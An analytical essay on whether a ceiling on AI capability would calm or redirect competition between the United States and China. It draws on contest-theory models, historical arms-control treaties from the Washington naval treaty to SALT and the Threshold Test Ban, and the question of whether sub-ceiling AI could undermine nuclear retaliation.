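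The effect of a cap also depends on the penalty for breaking it. In the reply, a fine leaves total costs unchanged, because the side that raises money more cheaply also pays the fine more cheaply. A penalty that hurts both sides equally, such as prison, narrows the gap between them and so increases the total. In *Caps on political contributions, monetary penalties and politician preferences* (2009), if the politician awarding the prize already favours one side, even fines change how much the lobbyists spend, and a tighter cap can increase their total spending.

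### Where the effort goes

People who expect competition to concentrate below a ceiling usually have displacement in mind, where rivals who cannot compete in one way put the effort into others. Kaplan and Wettstein include a simple model in which contestants combine money and effort into a score, and the highest score wins. A cap on money leads them to use more effort for the same score. Their total costs do not change, so the extra effort offsets all the money they save. Pastine and Pastine (2013) apply a similar model to American elections, with a cap on direct "hard money" donations and a costlier "soft money" channel left open.

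Arbatskaya and Mialon (2008), in *Multi-activity contests*, get a different result. In their model, two players compete in several activities at once, and the odds of winning depend on the product of each player's efforts in all of them. If a rule holds both players to the same level in one activity, their efforts there cancel out. Effort in the other activities rises only if the restriction makes the contest more even.

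For example, suppose two evenly matched players compete for a prize worth 100 through two activities that count equally and together make the contest as decisive as Tullock's with r at 1. Each player spends 12.5 on each activity, for a total of 50. If a treaty bans one activity, each still spends 12.5 on the other, so the total halves to 25 and neither player shifts spending to the activity that remains. This is because players in this model have no fixed budget to reallocate. Each spends on an activity until another unit of spending would add less than one unit to its expected winnings, and the ban doesn't change where that happens for the remaining activity.

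Now suppose one player is so much better at the banned activity that it wins 80% of the time, while the two are equally good at the activity that remains legal. Before the ban, the follower is discouraged and the leader can relax, so each spends only 8 on each activity. After the ban, each spends 12.5 on the legal one, 56% more than before. The ban concentrates competition in the legal activity, even though it reduces total spending from 32 to 25. If the follower had instead relied on the banned activity to make up for weakness in the legal one, the ban would have made the contest more lopsided and reduced effort in the legal activity too.

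This saving depends on efforts multiplying each other. Hausken (2020), in *Additive multi-effort contests*, studies efforts that add up, so that a player can win through one activity alone. Opening further activities can then reduce total waste, which suggests that closing one could increase it. AI competition probably involves both kinds of effort. A better model is worth more to a country with more chips to run it on, so those efforts multiply. But an army could make up for less capable drones by buying more of them.

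Fixed budgets would bring displacement back. A laboratory that has already hired its researchers and bought its chips will probably move them to permitted work before giving them up, and a ministry with money to spend on AI is unlikely to return it. In the short run, a cap might displace more effort than Arbatskaya and Mialon's model predicts, even between equally matched rivals.

Arbatskaya and Mialon also find that two players who are about equally good at an activity both gain from restricting it, but each has a reason to break the agreement if the activity is cheap enough. This is discouraging for AI because better algorithms keep making a forbidden training run cheaper.

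### A simulated limit on weapons

Wilmes (2023), in *Modelling a Race for Autonomy*, simulated a limit much closer to a capability ceiling. Her study, a Delft University of Technology master's thesis published by the Dutch research organisation TNO, follows two fictitious states as they build autonomous weapons such as drones over 30 years. The stronger state has a larger economy and a technological head start, but its stricter ethical standards mean it needs more people to operate each weapon. The weaker state's economy grows faster. Each state estimates the quantity and quality of the other's weapons and builds more when it thinks it is not superior enough.

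The limit applies to how independently a weapon can act. On a ten-level scale, neither state may go beyond level 5, at which a machine carries out its own suggestions only after a human approves them. Wilmes ran the model 1,000 times for each policy, varying the starting conditions, and counted a run as an arms race if a state's defence spending rose by more than 50% within five years.

Without a limit, 40% of the runs produced a race. That share fell to 24% when the limit applied from the start, 30% when it began halfway through, and 32% when it began after one state had reached level 5. The limit therefore prevented between a fifth and two-fifths of the races.

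The remaining races were more about the quantity of weapons. A state with better weapons had felt less need to buy more, but once both states had reached level 5, they could get ahead only by adding weapons. Less autonomous weapons also need more operators, so the states were partly racing to recruit, which favored the weaker state because it needed fewer people per weapon. Wilmes judged the winner by multiplying the number of weapons by their effectiveness at the end of the 30 years. By that measure, the stronger state won 24% of the races without a limit and 10% to 15% with one.

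It is less clear whether the stronger state lost overall. Wilmes writes that the stronger state won only about a third of all runs under a limit, but the figures in her results table imply 36% to 40%, compared with 40% without a limit. The limit made runs without a race more common, and the stronger state did better in those, which roughly made up for the races it lost.

Wilmes also tested a policy that resembles American chip controls, in which the stronger state cuts off its rival's access to key components and skilled researchers once the rival's weapons seem as good as its own. According to the same table, races fell only from 40% to 35% of runs, and the stronger state won 18% of them. Like the limit on autonomy, this policy restricted the quality of weapons but not their quantity. Races fell to 10% of runs when the stronger state could also cut off the rival's funding, which Washington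 could hardly do to Beijing.

The percentages are weak evidence about the United States and China, because Wilmes estimated many of the model's inputs and her states react by formula, much as Richardson's do, without negotiating, trading or fighting. But the shift from quality to quantity does not depend on the exact numbers. It would happen wherever rivals had relied on better weapons to avoid buying more of them.

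### When rivals are level

A ceiling would probably bring rivals closer together over time, because the leader would have to stop at the line while the follower could keep advancing towards it. Most models of technology races predict that both try harder as the gap narrows. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, finds that states put the most resources into a new weapon when they are technologically level. The leader outspends the laggard, but both spend more as the laggard catches up. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, randomly paired participants in laboratory races to reach a research target and found that average individual effort was highest when the two were tied.

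Rivals can spend large sums on military research. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, notes that American defence spending rose 38% in real terms between 1981 and 1987, while spending on military research and development doubled. In the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for about half of the world's military spending but around 80% of its military research spending.

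In the kind of weapons race Koubi describes, however, level rivals try hard because the next step might win the race. Rivals at a cap have agreed not to take that step. If they trust each other to comply, research towards it has little value, and being level should not make them try harder. If they don't, each may keep preparing to cross the cap in case the other does, and being level would again increase their effort.

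Koubi concluded in a 1998 paper that states can introduce treaties restricting weapons research only at the beginning of a race, before any major breakthrough. If AI systems have already begun to speed up AI research, as Amodei wrote in September, the United States and China may be near the end of that period or past it.

### A cap on results

Che and Gale's original cap limits what each side spends. Kaplan and Wettstein remark that in lobbying one can cap money but not effort or the final score. A ceiling on AI would try to cap the score, meaning the capability each side achieves, and leave spending free. Limits on chips or training compute are closer to a spending cap.

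If capability alone decided the contest, capping the result would have an advantage, because neither side would spend more than it cost to reach the line, and that cost would fall as algorithms improved. Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 to one side and 60 to the other, and that reaching the line costs 29 in the first round. Both sides pay, spending 58 in total, which is more than they would spend without a cap. If reaching the line costs only 10 in a later round, they spend 20 in total. A cap might therefore intensify competition when rivals first come within reach of the line and calm it afterwards.

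But a line that costs less to reach would attract more competitors. Che and Gale show that without a cap, only the two contestants that value the prize most will spend anything, but a low enough cap brings in others. For example, a third contestant that values the prize at 54 stays out when there is no cap. If reaching the line costs 17, it can join the other two for a one-in-three chance of winning, which is worth 18 to it. The three then spend 51 in total, slightly more than the two would have spent without a cap. The third contestant could be another country or, within one country, another company.

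The effect of a cap also depends on how ties are broken. In Che and Gale's model, a fair coin flip decides the winner when both sides reach the cap. Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, shows that other tie-breaking rules lead to different outcomes. If the stronger side won 70% of ties, for example, matching a cap of 29 would bring the weaker side only 18 on average, and it would no longer match the cap every time. Between two countries with equally capable AI, the tie-breaker would be something the ceiling didn't limit, such as how many copies of a model each could run or how many machines it could build. A large advantage there would discourage the follower from competing, whereas both sides would have more reason to compete if they were evenly matched.

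The effect also depends on how high the cap is. In Che and Gale's model, the cap most likely to raise spending is one that the weaker side can only just afford to match every time. A much higher cap changes little, and a much lower one reduces spending. The near-freeze that Scher and colleagues propose would be a low cap, at least for training new models, while the Statement on Superintelligence would set a far higher one. Negotiators could not set the cap precisely, because they would not know how much each government valued winning. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that under this uncertainty, a lower cap always reduces expected total spending, though it may raise spending in a particular case.

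Few models deal with limits on AI directly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence as a single yes-or-no choice by two players, and leaves a race that unfolds over time to future work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such a race. Two AI companies choose at every moment how fast to advance. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed, and whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. No treaty binds the companies, so safety research caps their progress only if they choose to stay within it.

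The companies race past the ceiling when the risk of disaster is low, but can sustain restraint when it is high. In that case, companies that start level and below the ceiling race to it at full speed, then advance only as fast as safety research does. Suppose racing together would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year, and keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 5%. Both are then better off keeping pace together if racing would carry a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year. At intermediate levels of risk, they may either race or hold back, because a company that expects its rival to race may see no point in slowing down alone.

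So companies in this model compete as hard as they can below the line and may still stop at it. Development is free in the model, so it can't be used to predict whether a ceiling would lead them to spend more. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

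## What did rivals do under earlier arms limits?

Several times in the past century, rival powers have agreed to cap a weapon while leaving anything below the cap legal. Battleships and missiles are very different from AI, but these agreements are the best evidence of what real governments do when they reach a limit.

### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan all planned large new fleets. Japan's naval spending had risen from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921, as Fanning (1995), in *Peace and Disarmament*, reports. On 6 February 1922 the three governments, with France and Italy, signed a treaty in Washington to stop the race. It was aimed mainly at capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. No new one could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start building one until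 November 1931. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), also set totals for each navy, in tons:

| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | Other warships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | No total |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | No total |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | No total |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | No total |
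| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | No total |

Any other warship could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches. A navy could have as many of these as it could pay for.

Cruisers had normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, but navies now built "treaty cruisers" of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, writes that the designers simply wanted the most powerful ship that would escape the rules for capital ships. An article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) complained that no navy could now do without a type that European navies had found no justification for in the war. These ships were slower than many of the light cruisers they were supposed to hunt, and they could not survive contact with battleships. In 1926 a senior British official said that his own navy's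 new cruisers had too many guns and too little protection.

The treaty was only partly to blame for the competition in 10,000-ton cruisers. American naval planners had proposed building ten of them in 1920, and the same board of admirals advised on the limit that the United States proposed in Washington a year later. That limit was just high enough to allow a ship the US Navy already wanted. The treaty probably made that ship a standard that other navies felt they had to match.

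Cruisers grew faster in size than in number. American admirals asked for sixteen of the new type in 1924, but Congress authorised eight and at first paid for only two. Britain's short-lived Labour government cut a planned eight cruisers to five. Naval budgets fell overall, and Roger Dingman, in a history for the U.S. Naval Institute, writes that present-day historians generally agree that the naval treaties reduced defence spending and improved international relations. That is hard to reconcile with the 1931 article's complaint that the treaty cruiser would raise naval spending "all along the line".

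The quarrel moved to cruisers, however. When the naval powers met in Geneva in 1927 to limit smaller ships, the British and Americans could not agree on the number or size of cruisers each should have. Relations between the two countries sank to their lowest point of the period, although Winston Churchill dismissed the dispute as a fuss over "silly little cruisers". By 1929, according to Hall, the two countries were on the brink of a race to build cruisers.

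A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed the gap by also capping cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not agree to the new totals. For the next four years, Britain and the United States kept their fleets of smaller ships at about their existing size, well below the treaty limits. This counts against the idea that rivals always rush to build up to a cap. They held back partly because both expected the next conference to lower the limits, which might soon force them to scrap new ships. A cap that everybody expects to rise, like the one in Plan A, would create the opposite incentive, because whatever a country had built up at the cap would become more useful when the cap rose.

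Japan, by contrast, built to the limits in every class and sometimes exceeded them. Its navy declared two classes of cruiser at 10,000 tons, but they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more. The government also gave the navy extra money in return for accepting the London treaty. It then scheduled many ships from its 1931 and 1934 building programmes for completion in 1937, just after the limits were due to lapse.

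Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had forced the treaty through, was shot within weeks of its approval and later died. Admirals who opposed the limits gradually took control of the navy. Japan demanded equality with Britain and the United States, gave the two years' notice that the 1922 treaty required, and walked out of the last conference in January 1936. The limits ended that December. Japan then built battleships of about 66,000 tons, nearly twice the old maximum.

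The same treaties therefore eased the rivalry between Britain and the United States but worsened the one between Japan and the United States. Britain could not have outbuilt the United States and was glad to settle for equality. Many Japanese officers saw a limit of 60% of the American battleship total as an insult and a danger. Dingman argues that years of bargaining had turned fleet ratios into measures of a country's safety and status. A ceiling that held the United States and China to the same level would avoid that insult, but the country in front would have to give up its lead.

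### Launchers and warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, with two agreements. One was a five-year freeze on underground silos and submarine launch tubes for long-range ballistic missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union 1,618. The United States had 656 submarine tubes and could go up to 710 by giving up older launchers, while the Soviet Union had 740 and could go up to 950 in the same way. Counting both silos and tubes, the freeze held the Americans to 1,710 launchers and the Soviets to 2,358.

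Washington accepted the smaller number because the agreement froze launchers, where the Soviet Union was gaining, but did not limit warheads, where the United States was ahead. The United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads each, which could be aimed at different targets. American officials' briefing notes from that month, the *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), explained that the new Minuteman III missile would raise the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without any new silos. The notes added that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers anyway.

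The American advantage did not last. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1973 and began deploying them soon after. The largest, the SS-18, could carry ten warheads. Over the 1970s, each side at least doubled the number of warheads on its long-range forces.

This was more dangerous than the shift from battleships to cruisers. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one. If every missile carries ten, one missile can destroy five. Each side then has more reason to strike first in a crisis and more reason to fear that the other will. Submarines at sea were still hard to find, so both countries kept a second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack. But the limit on launchers had led them to put effort into weapons that made silos less safe.

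Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, so the two governments capped launchers but competed on the number of warheads.

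It is less clear that the freeze caused the growth. The United States had begun to deploy multiple warheads in 1970, two years before the agreement, and would surely have continued without it. The freeze expired in 1977, though both sides said they would keep to it while they negotiated a successor, SALT II, which would have limited the number of missiles with multiple warheads. They signed SALT II in 1979, but the US Senate never approved it.

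### Missile defences

The other agreement of May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, is the best example of a limit that closed off a whole line of competition. It allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty forbade nationwide defences, as well as developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

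The defences that the treaty still allowed were of little use against a superpower. Even if all 100 permitted interceptors had hit their targets, they would have stopped fewer than 5% of the 2,100 warheads planned for the US Minuteman force alone. The United States finished its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. Neither country built a nationwide missile defence before the United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002.

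Supporters also credit the treaty with preventing an offensive arms race. If one country builds defences, its rival needs more warheads to be sure some get through, so a cap on defences should reduce the demand for warheads. The record only partly supports this. American officials had justified multiple warheads largely as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, but kept deploying them after the treaty had removed most of that threat. The number of warheads might have risen even further without the treaty, but there is no way to check.

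Poor technology also helped the ban on defences. Interceptors were expensive and easy to overwhelm, so the two countries were giving up something that neither was confident it could build. Competition revived when hopes for the technology did. President Reagan began a large research programme on missile defence in 1983, and his administration argued for a looser reading of the treaty's limits on testing. The Soviet Union meanwhile built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and admitted in 1989 that it violated the treaty. This history fits Koubi's conclusion that treaties restricting weapons research have to come before any major breakthrough.

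### Nuclear tests near the limit

Before 1974, governments could test a nuclear weapon of any size. The Soviet Union had set off one of about 50 megatons in 1961, equal to 50 million tons of conventional explosive. Earlier agreements barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing above ground. On 3 July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. American negotiators had wanted a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

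Existing weapons of any size stayed legal, and both countries could still design and test new ones below the limit, which they did for years. The US government listed the yields of many of its later tests only as between 20 and 150 kilotons.

The limit did them little military harm, because they could make up for lower explosive force with better accuracy. As a rough rule, a warhead's power to destroy a hardened target such as a silo rises with the two-thirds power of its yield and falls with the square of the distance by which it misses. Halving the miss distance therefore helps as much as multiplying the yield by eight, so a 150-kiloton warhead that lands twice as close is as effective against such a target as a 1.2-megaton one. The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* credits the limit with reducing the explosive force of new warheads. That is probably right, but improvements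 in guidance were also leading designers toward lower yields.

Compliance was hard to measure because each country estimated the size of the other's tests from seismic waves, whose strength depends on the rock, the water in it and the depth of the water table as well as on the explosion. On a typical calibration, a tenfold increase in yield adds about 0.75 to the seismic magnitude, so an error of 0.2 in magnitude can make a 150-kiloton test look like 280 kilotons. The negotiators expected such problems. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry that reproduces the understanding, they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would be grounds for consultation but would not count as violations.

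That margin did not prevent a dispute. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists replied that the rock under the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so formulas based on American tests made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. Questions about verification were the main reason the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

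Both governments had said in the meantime that they would respect the limit, and they seem to have mostly done so. But the treaty, which was supposed to build trust, had led to years of accusations, largely because both sides tested close to the limit and neither could measure the other's tests well from a distance. Evaluators trying to determine whether an AI system was just above or just below a capability line would face a similar problem, with less physics to rely on. Two laboratories can get different results from the same model by giving it different tools or more time.

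### Missiles just under a guideline

Of the earlier limits, the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six allies set up in 1987, most resembles a capability ceiling in form. Members apply a strong presumption against exporting missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms a distance of at least 300 kilometres. They consider exports of missiles with the range but not the payload case by case. The regime is informal and has no legal force, and it does not limit what members build for themselves.

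Russia joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995. CSIS's *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)* gives the Russian army's version of the Iskander missile a range of 400 to 500 kilometres and a payload of up to 700 kilograms. The export version has a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, just below the regime's guidelines of 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms. Army Technology describes the export version as designed to meet the regime's terms. Armenia has bought this version, but Belarus, a close Russian ally, has one with a range of 400 kilometres.

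Figures like these depend on how the owner uses the missile. A lighter warhead lets it fly farther, and the MTCR Handbook's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* warns that a system's inherent capability may differ significantly from its manufacturer's specification. Officials are supposed to judge what a missile could do with a different load. They would have to make a similar judgment about an AI model that tested below the line, because its owner might later train it further or run many copies together.

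The guideline also changed over time, becoming stricter for missiles and looser for some drones. It was originally written with nuclear warheads in mind. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter, and the members extended their controls to missiles below the original payload limit. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* reports that in July 2020 the United States loosened its own interpretation of the rules for drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, lifting the strictest restriction on American models such as the Predator and Reaper. By then, drones had become an important export, and countries outside the regime were selling them freely.

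It is hard to tell whether the regime calmed competition. It probably made long-range missiles harder to buy, but India, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan all developed missiles that can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, with varying amounts of foreign help, and some of them went on to sell missiles. The regime limits what suppliers sell to others but leaves them free to compete with one another in their own arsenals, so it is better evidence of how people design weapons to stay under a threshold than of how rivals behave under a shared cap.

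### Why some limits calmed and others redirected

The breadth of earlier arms limits explains much of whether they calmed rivalries. The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, and the SALT freeze did not limit warheads, and in both cases the rivals competed in those weapons. The London treaty calmed Britain and the United States by extending the caps to the ships they were about to race to build. The ABM Treaty covered every place from which a country might try to shoot down a missile. Hall concludes that the naval system broke down because it was not comprehensive in technology or geography. Britain had to keep to limits agreed with Japan and the United States while watching the French and Italian fleets, which the London totals did not cover. By this standard, the near-freeze that Scher and colleagues propose is more likely to calm a rivalry than the much narrower Statement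 on Superintelligence.

Easy measurement helped less than one might expect. Warships are about as easy to measure as weapons can be, since nobody can hide one or build one quickly, yet Japan still seems to have understated the weight of its cruisers by thousands of tons. SALT limited launchers partly because they were easy to count, and it missed what mattered more. The size of nuclear tests was hard to measure, which led to a long argument about cheating but no great rush of new weapons. Poor measurement seems to produce suspicion, while a measure that is accurate but too narrow seems to move the competition elsewhere. Limits on training compute would risk moving the competition elsewhere, and limits on tested capabilities would risk producing suspicion.

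The military value of the weapons that stay legal probably matters most. The superpowers stopped competing in permitted missile defences because it was pointless. Treaty cruisers were of little use in the Second World War, which saw few of the gun battles they were built for, so much of the effort spent on them was wasteful but fairly harmless. Multiple warheads were extremely useful, and both sides built thousands. Aircraft carriers were useful too. The Washington treaty capped them but left plenty of room to build more, and they were the only large warships that designers could work on during the pause in battleship building. *Arms Control and Arms Race*, an encyclopedia article, argues that the treaty helped shift money and attention towards carriers, with serious consequences for the war in the Pacific.

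Defenders of these treaties can argue that redirected competition was still cheaper or safer than unrestricted competition, and the naval case supports them. American naval advisers hoped for 820,000 tons of capital ships before the 1921 conference, and the treaty allowed 525,000. By 1931 the United States planned eighteen treaty cruisers, totaling 180,000 tons. Even if the treaty prompted all of them, they replaced only about three-fifths of the tonnage the advisers had given up. The pace of change also slowed. Hall finds that a battleship, cruiser or submarine of 1937 was not radically different from one built fifteen years earlier, which he says of no other peacetime period of that length in the preceding century.

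The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that arms races in numbers are more dangerous than races in quality, partly because the growing sacrifices they demand tempt a state to end the competition by force. On that view, a limit on numbers, such as the one on battleships or launchers, makes competition safer by redirecting rivals toward quality. A ceiling on AI would instead push them toward numbers, as the simulated limit on autonomous weapons did. But the race to put multiple warheads on missiles was a race in quality, at least at first, and it made a first strike more tempting, so Huntington's rule is a weak guide to any particular weapon.

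Critics doubt that the treaties deserve credit even for the savings. Costlow (2022), a former Pentagon official who is sceptical of arms control, argues that the Washington treaty formalised cuts that voters and finance ministries were already demanding. Japan's navy minister had concluded that his country could not afford its planned fleet. Churchill, then in charge of Britain's finances, thought that national budgets were the real limit on navies. If they were right, the Americans might never have built the 820,000 tons, and the treaty saved less than it seems. It could still have mattered by assuring each government that its rivals were stopping too. According to the 1931 article, the British could not afford to continue the race but could not risk stopping if others continued.

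A handful of famous treaties cannot settle whether arms limits calm rivals. Governments sign limits when they already have some wish to stop, and that wish may explain both the treaty and the calm that follows. International politics can also outweigh any effect of a limit, as happened with the naval treaties when the friendly 1920s gave way to the more hostile 1930s. Hall judged that the last naval agreements before the war allowed their signatories to do what they wanted and forbade only what they would not or could not have done anyway. Washington and Beijing could most easily agree on a ceiling of that kind, set so high that neither expected to reach it soon. They would remain free to build anything below it that was useful in a war.

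## Could AI below the ceiling defeat a nuclear power?

A ban on superintelligence can calm the race between the United States and China only if neither country could win outright with AI that stays legal. Winning outright would mean being able to attack, or credibly threaten to, without suffering nuclear retaliation. If permitted AI made that possible, the ban would leave both countries free to compete for the most dangerous prize.

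### What a decisive advantage requires

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. The obvious historical candidate is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons just after 1945, which readers debated in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by KatjaGrace (2014). One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had the bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. A third doubted that any American government would have accepted a fifty-fifty chance of hegemony or destruction.

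The Soviet Union had no bomb at that point. China has hundreds of nuclear missiles, which makes the test much harder. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it both improved military power faster than rivals could match and undermined nuclear retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects it to do both. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

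Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* offers a more testable definition, under which a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways of doing this in a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. An attacker could destroy the weapons, cut them off from the people who give the order to fire, shoot down the missiles after launch, or combine all three.

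### How sure would an attacker have to be?

Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is that figure raised to the 100th power:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
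| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers will probably leave at least one intact. The defender can undo much of a technical gain by building more launchers. Increasing the number from 100 to 200 cuts the attacker's chance of destroying them all from 37% to 13%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such a gamble pays. Let π be the chance that the strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of launching it. Striking is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

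(I + (1 − π)D)/π

If I is small, an attack with a 37% chance of success makes sense only if victory is worth at least 1.7 times the damage of nuclear retaliation, and it is hard to think of anything worth that much. At 90%, victory has to be worth only about a tenth of that damage. So an improvement that looks trivial, from 99% to 99.9% per launcher, could greatly change a leader's calculation.

The formula counts every failure as equally bad, but when an attacker with 99% success against each launcher fails to destroy them all, one to three launchers survive in almost every case. Specialists disagree about how much this matters. In the interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said most academics see little point in destroying 90% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal because they regard even the remaining 10% as devastating. American policymakers have long taken a different view,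 known as damage limitation, that losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two.

This is one reason planners may fear AI that falls well short of enabling a perfect first strike. If an attacker's success rate against each of 100 launchers rises from 90% to 99%, the average number left to retaliate falls from ten to one. The attacker would still be foolish to strike, but the defender's planners have to prepare for the chance that fewer survive than average. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in a report quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) that even a modest improvement in tracking enemy missiles might substantially undermine a state's sense of security. A frightened defender might build more weapons or plan to fire them sooner.

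All these calculations assume that the launchers' fates are independent, which they would not be. At the opposite extreme, all 100 would survive or be destroyed together. If the chance of destroying any one of them were still 99%, the attacker would have a 99% chance of destroying them all, instead of 37%, and a 1% chance of destroying none. A weakness common to the whole arsenal, such as a flaw in the network that carries launch orders, could therefore help an attacker far more than better aim. But correlation can also ruin an attack, because a kind of decoy that fools the targeting software in one place may fool it everywhere.

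An attacker also could not know which row of the table it was in. It would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a method fails less than once in a thousand attempts. Nobody can run even one realistic trial against another country's hidden missiles, because it would look like the start of a war.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and nuclear-powered submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Each can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so a strike that missed even one submarine would fail.

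AI could help find submarines by combining faint evidence from many sources, such as sonar, magnetic sensors, and satellite radar that looks for wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow whatever it found. None of this needs superintelligence, since much of it is pattern recognition that specialised systems already do. But it is hard to separate a few submarines from an enormous amount of noise. Suppose a navy divides 30 million square kilometres of ocean into 300,000 patches, ten of which contain a submarine. Software that raises a false alarm in one empty patch in a thousand would produce about 300 false alarms, or 30 for every real submarine.

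Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, reviewed technologies said to threaten submarines and found that only one, AI processing of passive sonar signals, can improve detection. He considers the improvement incremental and thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reaches a similar conclusion for the next 20 years and beyond. He argues that new sensors and drones are easier to install and maintain near home than in distant oceans, so they will probably protect submarines before they threaten them. This protection matters most for China and Russia, whose submarines are noisier than American ones and patrol closer to their coasts. Submarine operators can also jam sensors and use decoys that sound like submarines.

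OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring. It considers what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made what was once a century's progress, while navies would still be receiving submarines designed for the slower pace. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the new American missile submarine, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), and the class is due to serve until late in the century.

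The tenfold figure is an illustration, and Pruet and colleagues write that nobody can yet measure how much AI speeds up science. Faster research also would not change how sound travels through water. But Sanchez and Stefanick are forecasting decades ahead, and long-range forecasts like theirs are the most vulnerable to a change in the pace of research. A ban on superintelligence alone would probably still allow AI that sped up ocean science tenfold.

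### Finding mobile missiles

China and Russia also carry long-range missiles on trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges and move between them. These are more vulnerable than submarines because satellites can see them, and satellites have become much cheaper. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares French imaging satellites launched from 1986 with newer ones from the American company Planet. The French satellites weighed 1,800 kilograms and cost $200 million each, and a pair of them could photograph a target once a day, showing details down to 10 metres. Planet's satellites weigh 110 kilograms, cost less than $5 million each and show details down to half a metre. Its 21 satellites pass over a target six times a day on average, and the company plans to raise that to as many as 30 times a day.

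Increasing the number of passes fivefold, to 30 a day, would cut the area to search by a factor of 25. A truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour can travel up to 200 kilometres in the four hours that now separate two passes, but only 40 kilometres in the 48 minutes that would separate them at 30 passes a day. The area to search grows with the square of that distance.

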